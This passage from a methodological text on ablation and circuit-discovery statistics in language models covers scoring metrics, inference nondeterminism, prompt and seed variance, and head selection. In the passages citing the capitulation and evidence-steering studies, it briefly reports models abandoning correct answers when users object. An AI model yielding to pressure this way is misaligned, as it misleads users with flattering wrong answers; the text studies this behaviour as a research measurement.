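A greedy accuracy of zero can hide an ability that the model shows only some of the time. Researchers measure such abilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one has 0.60. Greedy accuracy on this prompt is zero, but pass@32 is $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or 97%. If an ablation lowers the right answer's probability to 0.02, pass@32 falls to 48% while greedy accuracy stays at zero.

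Log-probability also has a ceiling, because a probability can't exceed 1. With two possible answers, a fall in the logit difference from 10 to 8 lowers the right answer's probability from 0.99995 to 0.99966, which reduces the log-probability by only 0.0003 nats. A fall from −10 to −12 reduces it by about 2 nats. Logit difference is therefore the better measure for studying how a model works on tasks where it strongly favours the right answer. Someone who cares only about the model's behaviour may reasonably ignore a change of 0.0003 nats.

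### What each score can register

| Score | Registers | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | A change in which answer comes first | Any change in probability that leaves the same answer first |
| Log-probability | A change in the right answer's probability, even when that probability is tiny | Which rivals gained, and most changes near certainty |
| Logit difference | A change in the right answer's lead over a named rival, even near certainty | A third answer overtaking both |
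| KL divergence | A change anywhere in the distribution | Whether the change did harm or good |

The logit of the right answer alone is a poor score, because other tokens' logits may rise or fall with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) inserts head outputs from a run in which a model reasons in writing into a run in which it doesn't, on 32 short mathematics problems. On one multiplication problem, the logit of a token rose by 7.07, from 20.36 to 27.43, and its probability rose from 19.3% to 49.0%. The log-odds of the token against all the others rose by only 1.39. The combined logit of the other tokens (the log of their summed exponentials) must therefore have risen by about 5.7, so most of the rise in the token's logit did not make it more likely.

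Even the 30-point gain in probability doesn't show whether the greedy output changed. At 49.0%, the token ranks first unless a single other token has nearly all of the remaining 51%. The experiment used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, which compares the whole distributions and so doesn't depend on which token ranks first.

A single position can dominate the average divergence over a long output. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compares two modes of the same model and reports a KL divergence of 17 to 20 nats at the first token of the response, but only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token afterwards. In a 500-token response, the first token would contribute more than all the others together. The study excluded that token from the average because the intervention it tested, which stops heads from attending to part of the prompt,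 could not affect it. Anyone who reports an average divergence should state which positions it covers.

Measuring only accuracy can also miss a large change in how a model reaches its answers. *Backtracking is Decorative* examines reasoning models, which often write "Wait" partway through and try another approach. Removing an internal signal made the models do this about half as often, but they gave the right answer as often as before.

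### Ghost heads

The two-prompt example suggests that some heads should look important under greedy decoding and unimportant otherwise. *Ghost Heads Across Training*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports finding such heads. It follows OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, through pretraining, mid-training and RL-Zero, a form of reinforcement learning. At each stage, it uses one kind of activation patching to measure how far a head's output restores the right greedy answer, and another to measure how much that output changes the model's output distribution.

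The two measures agree on most components. They disagree on some attention heads, which the paper calls ghost heads, that have high greedy recovery but almost no effect on the distribution. Ghost heads are most prominent when the training objective changes, and they fade within each phase. By the end of mid-training, the patching effects are concentrated in a few heads that both measures agree on. The pattern also appears in three model families.

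Near-ties would explain these findings. If a disrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 and patching one head raises it to 0.51, the greedy answer recovers completely while the distribution hardly changes. The study also found conditions where near-ties should be common. On arithmetic and two sets of mathematics problems, pass@32 reached its plateau during pretraining while pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, lagged far behind. A model in that state often has the right answer among its candidates without giving it a clearly higher probability than the others.

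Reinforcement learning with RL-Zero also changes the training objective, but it did not bring ghost heads back, so a change of objective doesn't always produce them. RL-Zero raised pass@1 without changing pass@32, and two further tests indicated that it shifted the whole model without reorganising particular circuits. The number of ghost heads also depends on the thresholds a researcher chooses for "high" recovery and "almost no" effect. Still, a head that scores highly only under greedy decoding and at one point in training may not be a lasting part of how the model solves the task.

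### When greedy accuracy is the right score

Some deployed systems decode greedily, and for them greedy accuracy measures what users will see. If there are two possible answers, an ablation that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 doesn't change the output, but one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the output wrong. The test prompts should resemble the ones users send, because the result depends on how many prompts have nearly tied answers. If the deployed system samples at temperature 0.7, the experimenter should score answers sampled at that temperature.

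Greedy and sampled results can also agree closely. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* presents a method that steers a model's attention towards evidence in the prompt and away from a user's unsupported claim. Its main score is the share of replies that follow the evidence minus the share that follow the false claim. For every method on all five models, the average score over three seeds with the model's usual sampling settings was within four points of the greedy score. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.5 to 4.4 points, and the proposed method ranked first on every model under both kinds of decoding.

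Differences of a few points were less stable. On the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, four rival methods scored 42.4, 41.4, 39.6 and 37.2 under greedy decoding. With sampling, they scored 38.7, 38.2, 39.2 and 39.6 respectively, so the lowest-scoring of the four became the highest-scoring. The proposed method led the strongest rival by 8.4 points under greedy decoding and by 10.8 with sampling.

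The study gives limited reassurance about ablation because it steered attention to chosen tokens and left every head switched on. Its prompts also asked for a short answer or a choice among options. Its score is a difference between two rates, so a shift that raised or lowered both equally would cancel out. The study does show that near-ties can average out over 167 to 192 questions per condition.

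### One early token changes the rest

An ablation is more likely to flip at least one token in a longer output. If it flips one token in a thousand on average, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one flip. After the first flip, the intact and ablated models continue different texts. The ablated model may then make a mistake that the head played no part in, or avoid one that the intact model made.

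*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding errors alone can change a model's answer under greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues ran the same model on the same question under different hardware settings, with no ablation. At one position in the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word and the two answers diverged. They found that such small gaps between the top two tokens are common in reasoning models, which also write the longest outputs.

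An experimenter can remove this effect by giving the intact and ablated models the same written reasoning and comparing the probabilities they assign to the final answer. But a head that helps the model plan its reasoning may then show no effect, because the experimenter has supplied the reasoning. The experimenter can measure that role by letting each model write its own text. Averaging over several sampled texts makes the result depend less on any one early token, but leaves less computing time for other prompts.

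### Repeatable only in principle

Repeating a greedy run should give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

A language model adds up thousands of numbers at each step. Adding them in a different order can change the logits slightly, and if the top two tokens are nearly tied, greedy decoding can then pick the other one.

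Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) measured the effect on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", sent 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued by saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

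The effect on accuracy can be large. Yuan and colleagues tested four models under twelve combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve combinations. With FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of this model's outputs diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Accuracy on MATH500 varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16, because many of the divergent outputs still ended in the same result or offset one another.

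Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. It argues that the order changes with the batch size, which on a shared server depends on how many other people are using the server. When the lab replaced the standard routines with ones that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, which is strong evidence for its explanation on a shared server. Yuan and colleagues' twelve settings included different batch sizes, GPU counts and GPU types, so their results don't conflict with this explanation.

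*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a seed does not help. The available remedies need extra time or memory. FP32 doubles both compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, the batch-independent routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building these routines into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

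Sampling many answers also reduces the problem. On the 30 competition problems, the standard deviation for the same model in BF16 fell to 1.7 points when Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled answers per problem, and to 0.4 with 64. However, they varied only batch size and GPU count in this test. Making a greedy run repeatable does not make its result less arbitrary, because it only ensures that each near-tie is settled the same way every time.

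When the intact and ablated runs use different batch sizes, machines or number formats, the measured drop includes the numerical difference between them as well as the effect of the ablation. Running the intact model at two batch sizes gives a rough estimate of that difference. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, made a similar check on number formats. They asked models factual questions, objected to the answers, and recorded whether the models gave up correct ones. Switching from FP32 to BF16 changed the verdict on 11.6% of the exchanges. Their largest ablation effect was a fall of 4.8 points in the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B switched to a wrong answer. The two figures are not directly comparable, because changed verdicts can cancel out, but the researchers judged the risk large enough to run everything in FP32.

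### Loops, refusals and missing answers

Ablation requires hooks, and software that supports them may generate text differently from the software normally used to run the model. Aamir and Bin Adil found that greedy generation with a hook-based library fell into repetition loops in 13% of exchanges on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with less than 1% for a standard engine with the same weights. Greedy decoding makes a loop hard to leave because the model always chooses the most probable token, with no random draw to interrupt the repetition. The usual remedy is a penalty on repeated words, but the library applied it only when sampling.

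The ablation in this study removed a direction in the residual stream, which is one particular combination of its numbers, rather than a head or another single component. Loops occurred in 94 exchanges both with and without the ablation, so they did not create a false difference between the two conditions. They could still have made a real difference look smaller, because an exchange lost to a loop can't show whether the model would have held its answer. Aamir and Bin Adil found no clear effect on Llama-3.1-8B, with a change of +1.4 points and a 95% interval from −2.0 to +4.8. Leaving out the exchanges without a usable answer gave +0.4 points, so the conclusion did not depend on them. Aamir and Bin Adil also used the same software for both conditions in every comparison. If they had compared an ablated model under the hook-based library with an intact one under the standard engine, the difference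 in loops would have looked like an effect of the ablation.

A model can fail without giving a wrong answer by looping, refusing, reaching its length limit, or putting the right answer where the scoring program can't find it. Plain accuracy counts all of these as errors. Suppose an intact model gives a usable answer to 95% of questions and gets 80% of those right, for an accuracy of 76%. After an ablation, it gives a usable answer to only 60% and still gets 80% of those right, so its accuracy is 48%. The 28-point drop comes entirely from fewer usable answers.

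Merging the two kinds of failure can reverse a result. Aamir and Bin Adil compared two ways of objecting to an answer, a plain statement of doubt and an emotional appeal. When they counted only the cases where Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer, the odds of failure for the emotional appeal were 0.41 times those for the plain statement. When they also counted cases where the model gave no answer, the ratio was 1.47, although this second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

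In 50% to 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, the model gave no answer to the question and instead responded to the wording of the objection. For example, when the user claimed that the model's friends disagreed with it, some models replied that they had no friends.

The safest practice is to report separate counts of right, wrong and missing answers for both the intact and the ablated model. Accuracy among the usable answers alone can mislead, because an ablated model may fail to answer the hard questions but still score well on the easy ones. Answers classed as missing also need checking by hand. Aamir and Bin Adil used another language model as the judge and reread 200 of its verdicts. Of the 12 replies it had marked as unclear, seven contained a plainly correct answer.

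## What does a single run leave out?

The result of a single ablation run depends on the decoding method, the prompts and their wording, what replaces the component, and the training run that produced the model. Other choices would have given a somewhat different effect, and one run is not enough to estimate how different.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | What a single choice leaves open |
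|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Draw new prompts from the same population | Whether the effect holds for other prompts of the same kind |
| Wording | Put the same task into other templates | Whether the effect depends on one way of asking |
| Counterfactual inputs | Take the replacement value from a different prompt | Whether the effect depends on the value inserted |
| Decoding samples | Generate again with a new decoding seed | Whether a few chance tokens decided the result |
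| Calibration data | Recompute averages or fitted constants on other text | Whether the effect depends on the text behind the replacement |
| Training runs | Retrain the model with a new seed | Whether the effect belongs to this model or to the way of training it |

Control heads add another source, because one random draw can do far more damage than the next.

Repeating a run shows only the variation caused by what changes between repeats. Suppose an experimenter ablates a head on 100 questions and repeats the run with five decoding seeds. The spread of the five results shows how much random token sampling affects the result on those 100 questions. If the model happens to rely on the head more for these questions than for most, all five results will overestimate the head's effect. Under greedy decoding the spread would be close to zero, but the effect on another 100 questions could still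 be quite different.

Testing one trained model on 10,000 prompts can measure an effect very precisely, but it doesn't show whether a retrained copy would have a similar head. An engineer who wants to prune Llama 3.1 8B needs results for that model only, while a researcher who claims that language models generally develop a certain kind of head needs results from several training runs.

Calibration data cause errors that more test prompts can't remove. Mean ablation inserts the same average on every prompt, so an average taken from unusual text distorts every per-prompt effect. Reusing a single counterfactual prompt for every test prompt causes the same problem. Drawing a new counterfactual for each test prompt turns this error into variation between prompts, whose effect on the overall estimate shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

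### Prompts and samples with one fixed model

For one fixed model, a simple formula shows how prompts and decoding samples contribute to the error. Let $d_{ij}$ be the effect measured on prompt $i$ with the $j$-th pair of generations, one from the intact model and one from the ablated model. It has three parts:

$$d_{ij} = \Delta + u_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the population value, $u_i$ is the amount by which prompt $i$'s own average effect differs from it, and $e_{ij}$ is the chance variation from decoding. Write $\sigma_p$ for the standard deviation of $u_i$ and $\sigma_d$ for that of $e_{ij}$. If the experimenter draws $n$ prompts independently and takes $k$ samples on each, the variance of the average effect is

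$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{nk}.$$

Extra samples reduce only the decoding term, because all the samples on a prompt share the same $u_i$. Extra prompts reduce both terms.

Suppose that $\sigma_p = 0.30$ and $\sigma_d = 0.45$, and that the experimenter can afford 400 generations from each version of the model. With 400 prompts and one sample each, the standard error is

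$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30^2}{400} + \frac{0.45^2}{400}} = 0.027.$$

With 100 prompts and four samples each, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30^2}{100} + \frac{0.45^2}{400}} = 0.0375.$$

Taking four samples on each of 100 prompts uses the same compute as taking one sample on each of 400 prompts, but the standard error is 39% larger. Even with unlimited samples on the 100 prompts, the standard error would only fall to 0.030, which is still larger than with 400 prompts sampled once each.

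A common mistake is to treat the four samples on each of 100 prompts as 400 independent results. This gives a standard error of about 0.027 instead of 0.0375, which makes the confidence interval 28% too narrow. Averaging the samples on each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages, avoids the mistake.

Sometimes no more prompts are available. Yuan and colleagues averaged up to 64 answers per problem, but on the same 30 competition problems. With the standard deviations above, an estimate for problems of that kind in general would have a standard error of at least 0.055 if it used only 30 problems, however many answers the model wrote. If the claim is only about those 30 problems, variation between prompts doesn't add to the standard error, and sampling more answers is the right way to reduce it.

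### Circuits from resampled prompts

Much of the evidence on prompt variation comes from searches for circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit found on a set of prompts is a statistical estimate and should come with a measure of its uncertainty. They score edges, which are the connections that carry one component's output to another. The exact score of edge $e$ on prompt $x$ is

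$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big),$$

where $M_e(x)$ is the value the edge carries on $x$, $x'$ is a counterfactual prompt, and $Y$ is the score of the model's output, such as the logit difference. This is counterfactual ablation of a single connection, with the sign reversed.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Scoring one edge exactly on one prompt takes two runs of the model, so scoring them all on 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Researchers usually estimate the scores instead from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a value. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the edge's values on the two prompts. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

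Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task and on a task where the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half the mean. When EAP was used to estimate the scores from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge can therefore matter much more on one prompt than on another, and the gradient estimate adds further noise.

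They then tested how much whole circuits change with the prompts. For each of eight combinations of model and task, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by resampling the prompts, searched for a circuit on each, and compared the circuits in pairs. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14.

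| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks because that circuit has only one edge under the standard settings. The average overlap across the other seven combinations is 0.50.

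Two other tests gave higher overlaps, 0.790 for new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The gap between bootstrap and new datasets is surprising, because a bootstrap dataset is meant to imitate a fresh sample of the same size. On the "Mary and John" task, circuits for Llama 3.2 1B also disagreed with the full model far more often in the bootstrap test (66% of prompts) than with new datasets (15%). Resampling alone is unlikely to cause so large a gap, so the datasets probably differed in size or content as well. The bootstrap overlap of 0.561 is therefore not a clean measure of how much circuits depend on which prompts are sampled.

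### When the method changes

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the gradient estimates, the ways of combining scores across prompts, and the replacement values. They ran seven configurations on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and measured each circuit's overlap with the most typical one. On the later-year task, two circuits had overlaps of only 0.086 and 0.098. On the "Mary and John" task, one had an overlap of 0.071. Two researchers using the same model and prompts but different configurations could therefore report almost entirely different circuits.

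Some low overlaps reflect a difference in size more than a disagreement about edges. The most typical later-year circuit has 28 edges. Another configuration found 16 edges, all of them among the 28, but its overlap was only 16/28, or 0.571. On the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, a circuit of 448 edges had an overlap of 0.016 with a circuit of seven edges, which is the value that results when the larger circuit contains the smaller one. The later-year circuit with an overlap of 0.086, however, has ten edges, and its overlap implies that it shares only three with the 28-edge circuit, so these two methods did choose different edges.

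Differences between circuits are also weak evidence that the model's own mechanism is unstable if the circuits often disagree with the model. On the "Mary and John" task, five of the seven configurations gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on 69% of prompts, too often to explain how the model does the task. The later-year circuits are stronger evidence because six of the seven disagreed with the model on only 19% to 20% of prompts, despite having different edges.

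Some edges did recur across methods. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The most common edge, from an MLP block near the end of the model to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The Jaccard index counts all edges equally, so circuits that share a stable core of edges can still have a low overlap if their other edges differ.

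Results also depend on the counterfactual input. In another test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues made the counterfactual by adding random noise to the prompt's embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The relative spread in overlap between circuits was largest at a strength of about 0.2. They point out that changing the strength also changes the question, since different components may respond to small and large disturbances. A circuit found at a single strength therefore supports claims only about that strength.

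### Noisy scores or a sharp cutoff?

Méloux and colleagues attribute the unstable circuits largely to the variation in edge scores between prompts. But a circuit depends on each edge's average score, and averages vary much less than single scores. If an edge's standard deviation is half its mean $\mu$, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is

$$\frac{0.5\,\mu}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.05\,\mu,$$

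or 5% of the mean. Even a gradient estimate whose standard deviation equals its mean would have a standard error of 10%. Huang's nearly identical head rankings on two sets of 100 prompts also suggest that averages can be stable.

Small errors in the averages can still change a circuit, because each edge is either included or left out. Suppose there is room for one more edge, and two candidates have true scores of 1.00 and 0.95, each measured with a 5% standard error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the weaker edge will score higher in about 23% of experiments, and two separate experiments will lead to different choices 36% of the time. If the weaker edge had a true score of 0.50, it would practically never score higher.

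The instability of a circuit therefore depends on how many edges have scores near the cutoff. Rules for keeping the circuit connected can increase this instability. After choosing the edges, many search programs delete any that aren't on a complete path from the input to the output. If one edge near the output just misses the cutoff, the program may also delete a chain of edges that feed into it, even though their own scores were high enough.

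Méloux and colleagues partly accept this account. They say that small fluctuations grow into large differences between circuits during averaging and selection. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters. This could mean that the model has several equally good circuits, but they could not rule out that a few borderline edges caused the clusters.

Experimenters can tell how much of the instability comes from selection by comparing the scores before applying a cutoff. If the average scores from two sets of prompts agree closely but the circuits don't, selection is the main cause. Repeating the comparison at several circuit sizes would show whether a particular cutoff falls where many edges have similar scores. Using more prompts helps to separate such edges, but it doesn't correct a gradient estimate that is consistently too high or too low for an edge.

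### Better scores and different wordings

The method of estimating scores also matters. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) divide the variation into three kinds. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes with a new sample of the same kind of prompts, and rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the same task is reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's performance varies from prompt to prompt.

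To reduce resampling variance, they changed the way EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG moves from the counterfactual prompt to the original in $K$ equal steps and gives the gradient at each step the same weight. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the edge's value $a$ moved during that step. Writing $g_k$ for the gradient at step $k$, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

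Suppose $a$ moves from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and to 1 in the second, with gradients of 2 and 10. EAP-IG gives a score of 6. CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8, which is closer to the edge's real contribution because the steep gradient applied to only a tenth of the movement. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much ablating each one changes the output. EAP-IG sometimes ranks them wrongly.

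They tested both methods on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000, searched for a circuit on each, and compared the four circuits in pairs. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped more than those found with EAP-IG, or about equally, and matched the full model's behaviour about as well. Some of the instability in earlier searches therefore came from the scoring method and not from the model. However, four circuits give only six overlaps, and these are not independent.

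Better scoring did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts, written in a range of templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be worded in countless ways. Experiments on small models and simple tasks can't establish that, but they do give good reason to limit a claim to the templates tested.

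Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, which seems to conflict with this result, but they measured something different. They compared circuits based on averages over whole datasets, which can hide large differences between individual prompts. They also left subject–verb agreement out of their paraphrasing test because the prompts for that task were so simple.

An average over mixed templates can mislead in the same way when the experimenter ablates a single component. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum post, describes a feature that seemed important for the "Mary and John" task as a whole but turned out to be active only when the repeated name was the first of the two names. If such prompts make up half the dataset, and the effect is 0.8 on them and zero on the rest, the average is 0.4. Calculating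 the effect separately for each template would reveal this split, whereas adding more prompts would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

The sample-wise variance that Wu and colleagues call "largely benign" comes mostly from the way they score circuits. They compare how much the circuit's output and the full model's output change between the counterfactual prompt and the original. If these changes are $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ and $Q_{\text{full}}$, the unfaithfulness of the circuit on that prompt is

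$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\,\right|.$$

Suppose the full model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60. The gap is 0.20 and $U$ is 0.25. If the full model's output changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is still 0.20, but $U$ is 20. On one real prompt, $U$ rose from 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges to about 80 for a larger one. Across prompts, $U$ tended to be highest where the full model's output barely changed, and the plain gap was usually small there.

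"Largely benign" therefore describes extreme values of this ratio. It doesn't extend to the finding that an edge's score varies by half its mean from prompt to prompt, because those scores are differences and have no small denominator. The warning also applies to any ablation study that reports damage as a percentage of each prompt's intact score.

### Training the same model again

All the results so far in this section come from models trained only once. If the claim is about a training method, the variance of the estimate gains another term, $\sigma_t^2/m$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the true effect between training runs and $m$ is the number of models tested. With one model, this term equals $\sigma_t^2$ regardless of the number of prompts, and the experiment gives no estimate of it.

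Suppose that the effect varies between trained models with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the prompt and decoding figures are the same as before. One model tested on 400 prompts, with one sample each, gives a standard error of 0.104 for the training method. Five models, each tested on a different set of 80 prompts, give a standard error of 0.052 with the same number of generations. But this requires training four more models, and that cost explains why most ablation studies of large models use only one ($m = 1$).

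Differences between training runs can be large. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained a model of about one million parameters three times, changing only the seed. They measured the share of attention that went to the first token, where heads often put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The shares in the three models were 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. A researcher who had trained only the second model would have concluded that it barely showed this pattern.

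The spread also depended on the training objective. When the same researchers trained the models to predict only the final answer, instead of a token at every position, the three shares were 5.1%, 4.6% and 5.0%. The variation between training runs can therefore differ greatly from one setting to another, so one study's figure for it may not apply to another study. These figures don't show how much ablation results vary in large models, because the models are tiny and the measurement is not an ablation effect.

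Head numbers are arbitrary, so head 3 in one training run may function like head 7 in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by their attention patterns instead. They trained models of 26 designs, with 50 runs for each design of two to eight layers and five for each 12-layer version of GPT-2 small. For each head in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another model, comparing attention weights on a set of prompts. A head's stability is its average similarity to its best matches in all the other models, where 1 means identical patterns.

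Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers, and longer prompts lowered stability further. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights smaller than its predecessor Adam does, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable without noticeably changing performance. The residual stream was more similar across models than the heads were, which may help explain how models with different heads can give similar outputs.

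The method always takes the best match in the layer, so even a head with no real counterpart gets a score above zero. A stability of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than middle-layer heads do. Some of the higher stability in those layers may arise because a close match is easier to find.

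Similar attention patterns don't guarantee similar ablation effects either. Within each layer, Bali and colleagues compared each head's stability across retrained models with the rise in perplexity when that head was ablated. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. The correlations were small and noisy, but they became more negative in later layers. This suggests that in those layers, the heads whose removal does the most damage tend to be the least likely to reappear in a retrained model. If that holds for larger models, researchers who study only the most important head would often be studying one of the least repeatable.

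### Five agents around one Gemma model

*Borrowed Geometry*, a study of the language model Gemma 4 31B, shows how much an ablation result can change when an experimenter repeats the training. The study took one layer of the model, left its weights unchanged, and trained a small network around it to control a simulated robot that moves cubes. Removing head 28 of the layer lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%. Removing head 5, a control from the same layer, lowered it to 46.7%. The drop from removing head 28 was therefore 3.2 times as large.

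Training the small network with five seeds, including the first run, gave an average ratio of 1.82, with a range from 1.17 to 3.20. The first run gave the 3.20, and the other four averaged about 1.48. Ablating head 28 did more damage than the control in all five agents. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give 0.078.

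Some of the spread across the five agents probably comes from the small number of trials, in which case the range overstates how much training alone changes the ratio. In the first result, which rests on 30 episodes per condition, the intact agent succeeded 19 times, the agent without head 28 three times and the agent without head 5, the control, 14 times. Removing head 28 therefore lost 16 successes and removing the control head lost 5, a ratio of 3.2. If removing the control head had lost one more success, the ratio would have been 2.7, and with one fewer it would have been 4.0.

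The choice of control head also made head 28 look more special than it was. When the experimenter removed each of the layer's 32 heads in turn from the first agent, head 28 ranked fourth. Removing it lowered the success rate by 53.3 points, compared with 56.7 to 60.0 points for the top three heads and an average of 25.9. The damage ratio was only 1.2 when the controls were three heads with output weights of similar size.

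The five seeds changed only the network around Gemma, which stayed the same, so they show how different agents use the same head. Retraining more agents cannot show whether a second Gemma, trained from scratch on the same text, would contain a similar head.

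## What goes wrong when only the top component in each layer is kept?

Keeping only the top component in each layer fixes the number of "important" components in advance. A 32-layer model always yields 32. This method selects a component even from a layer where none matters, and it misses two in a layer where three matter.

In Huang's results on GPT-2 small, three of the five heads with the largest effects were in the same layer. Keeping only the top head in each of the twelve layers would have missed two of those five and included nine heads with smaller effects.

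Super weights are an even clearer case. These are single numbers in a model's matrices whose removal can leave the model unable to write coherent text. Apple's web page *the super weight* lists the known ones for several open models. Phi-3 mini has six, three in layer 2 and three in layer 4. Picking one weight from each of its 32 layers would find at most two of the six, and at least 30 of the picks would not be on the list. OLMo-1B has two, both in layer 1, so one pick per layer would miss at least one of them.

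### Other ways to choose

| Rule | What the experimenter keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One pick per layer | The largest effect in every layer | The number kept depends only on the number of layers |
| Global ranking | All components, in order of effect | It gives no cutoff, and nearly tied components can swap places |
| Top-k | The $k$ largest effects in the whole model | Someone has to choose $k$, and the right number may differ between models |
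| Threshold | Every component whose effect exceeds a set value | Some components with no effect pass by chance |

Suppose the three largest effects in one layer are 9, 7 and 6 points, and the largest in another is 0.3. Keeping only the top head in each layer drops the heads with effects of 7 and 6 points but keeps the one with 0.3. Keeping the top three heads across all layers would select the heads with effects of 9, 7 and 6 points, and so would keeping every head above a threshold of 5 points. But the top-three rule would drop a large effect if a fourth head also had an effect of 6 points, and it would keep a small one if the third-largest effect were 1 point. The threshold would select the right heads in both cases.

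A threshold needs to account for measurement error. If a model has 1,024 heads with no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, about 23 heads will exceed 4 points by chance, and one or two will exceed 6. Unlike picking one head per layer, though, a threshold can select no heads from a layer.

Picking the largest effect in each layer is still a reasonable way to draw a profile of the model from input to output, but the experimenter needs to know how large the largest effect would be in a layer where no component matters.

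### The winner's curse

Each estimate is the true effect plus an error. Picking the largest of many estimates favors heads with positive errors, so the chosen head's estimate is usually too high, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

Take a layer of 32 heads, none of which has any effect on average, and suppose that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard error $\sigma$. The expected value of the largest estimate is

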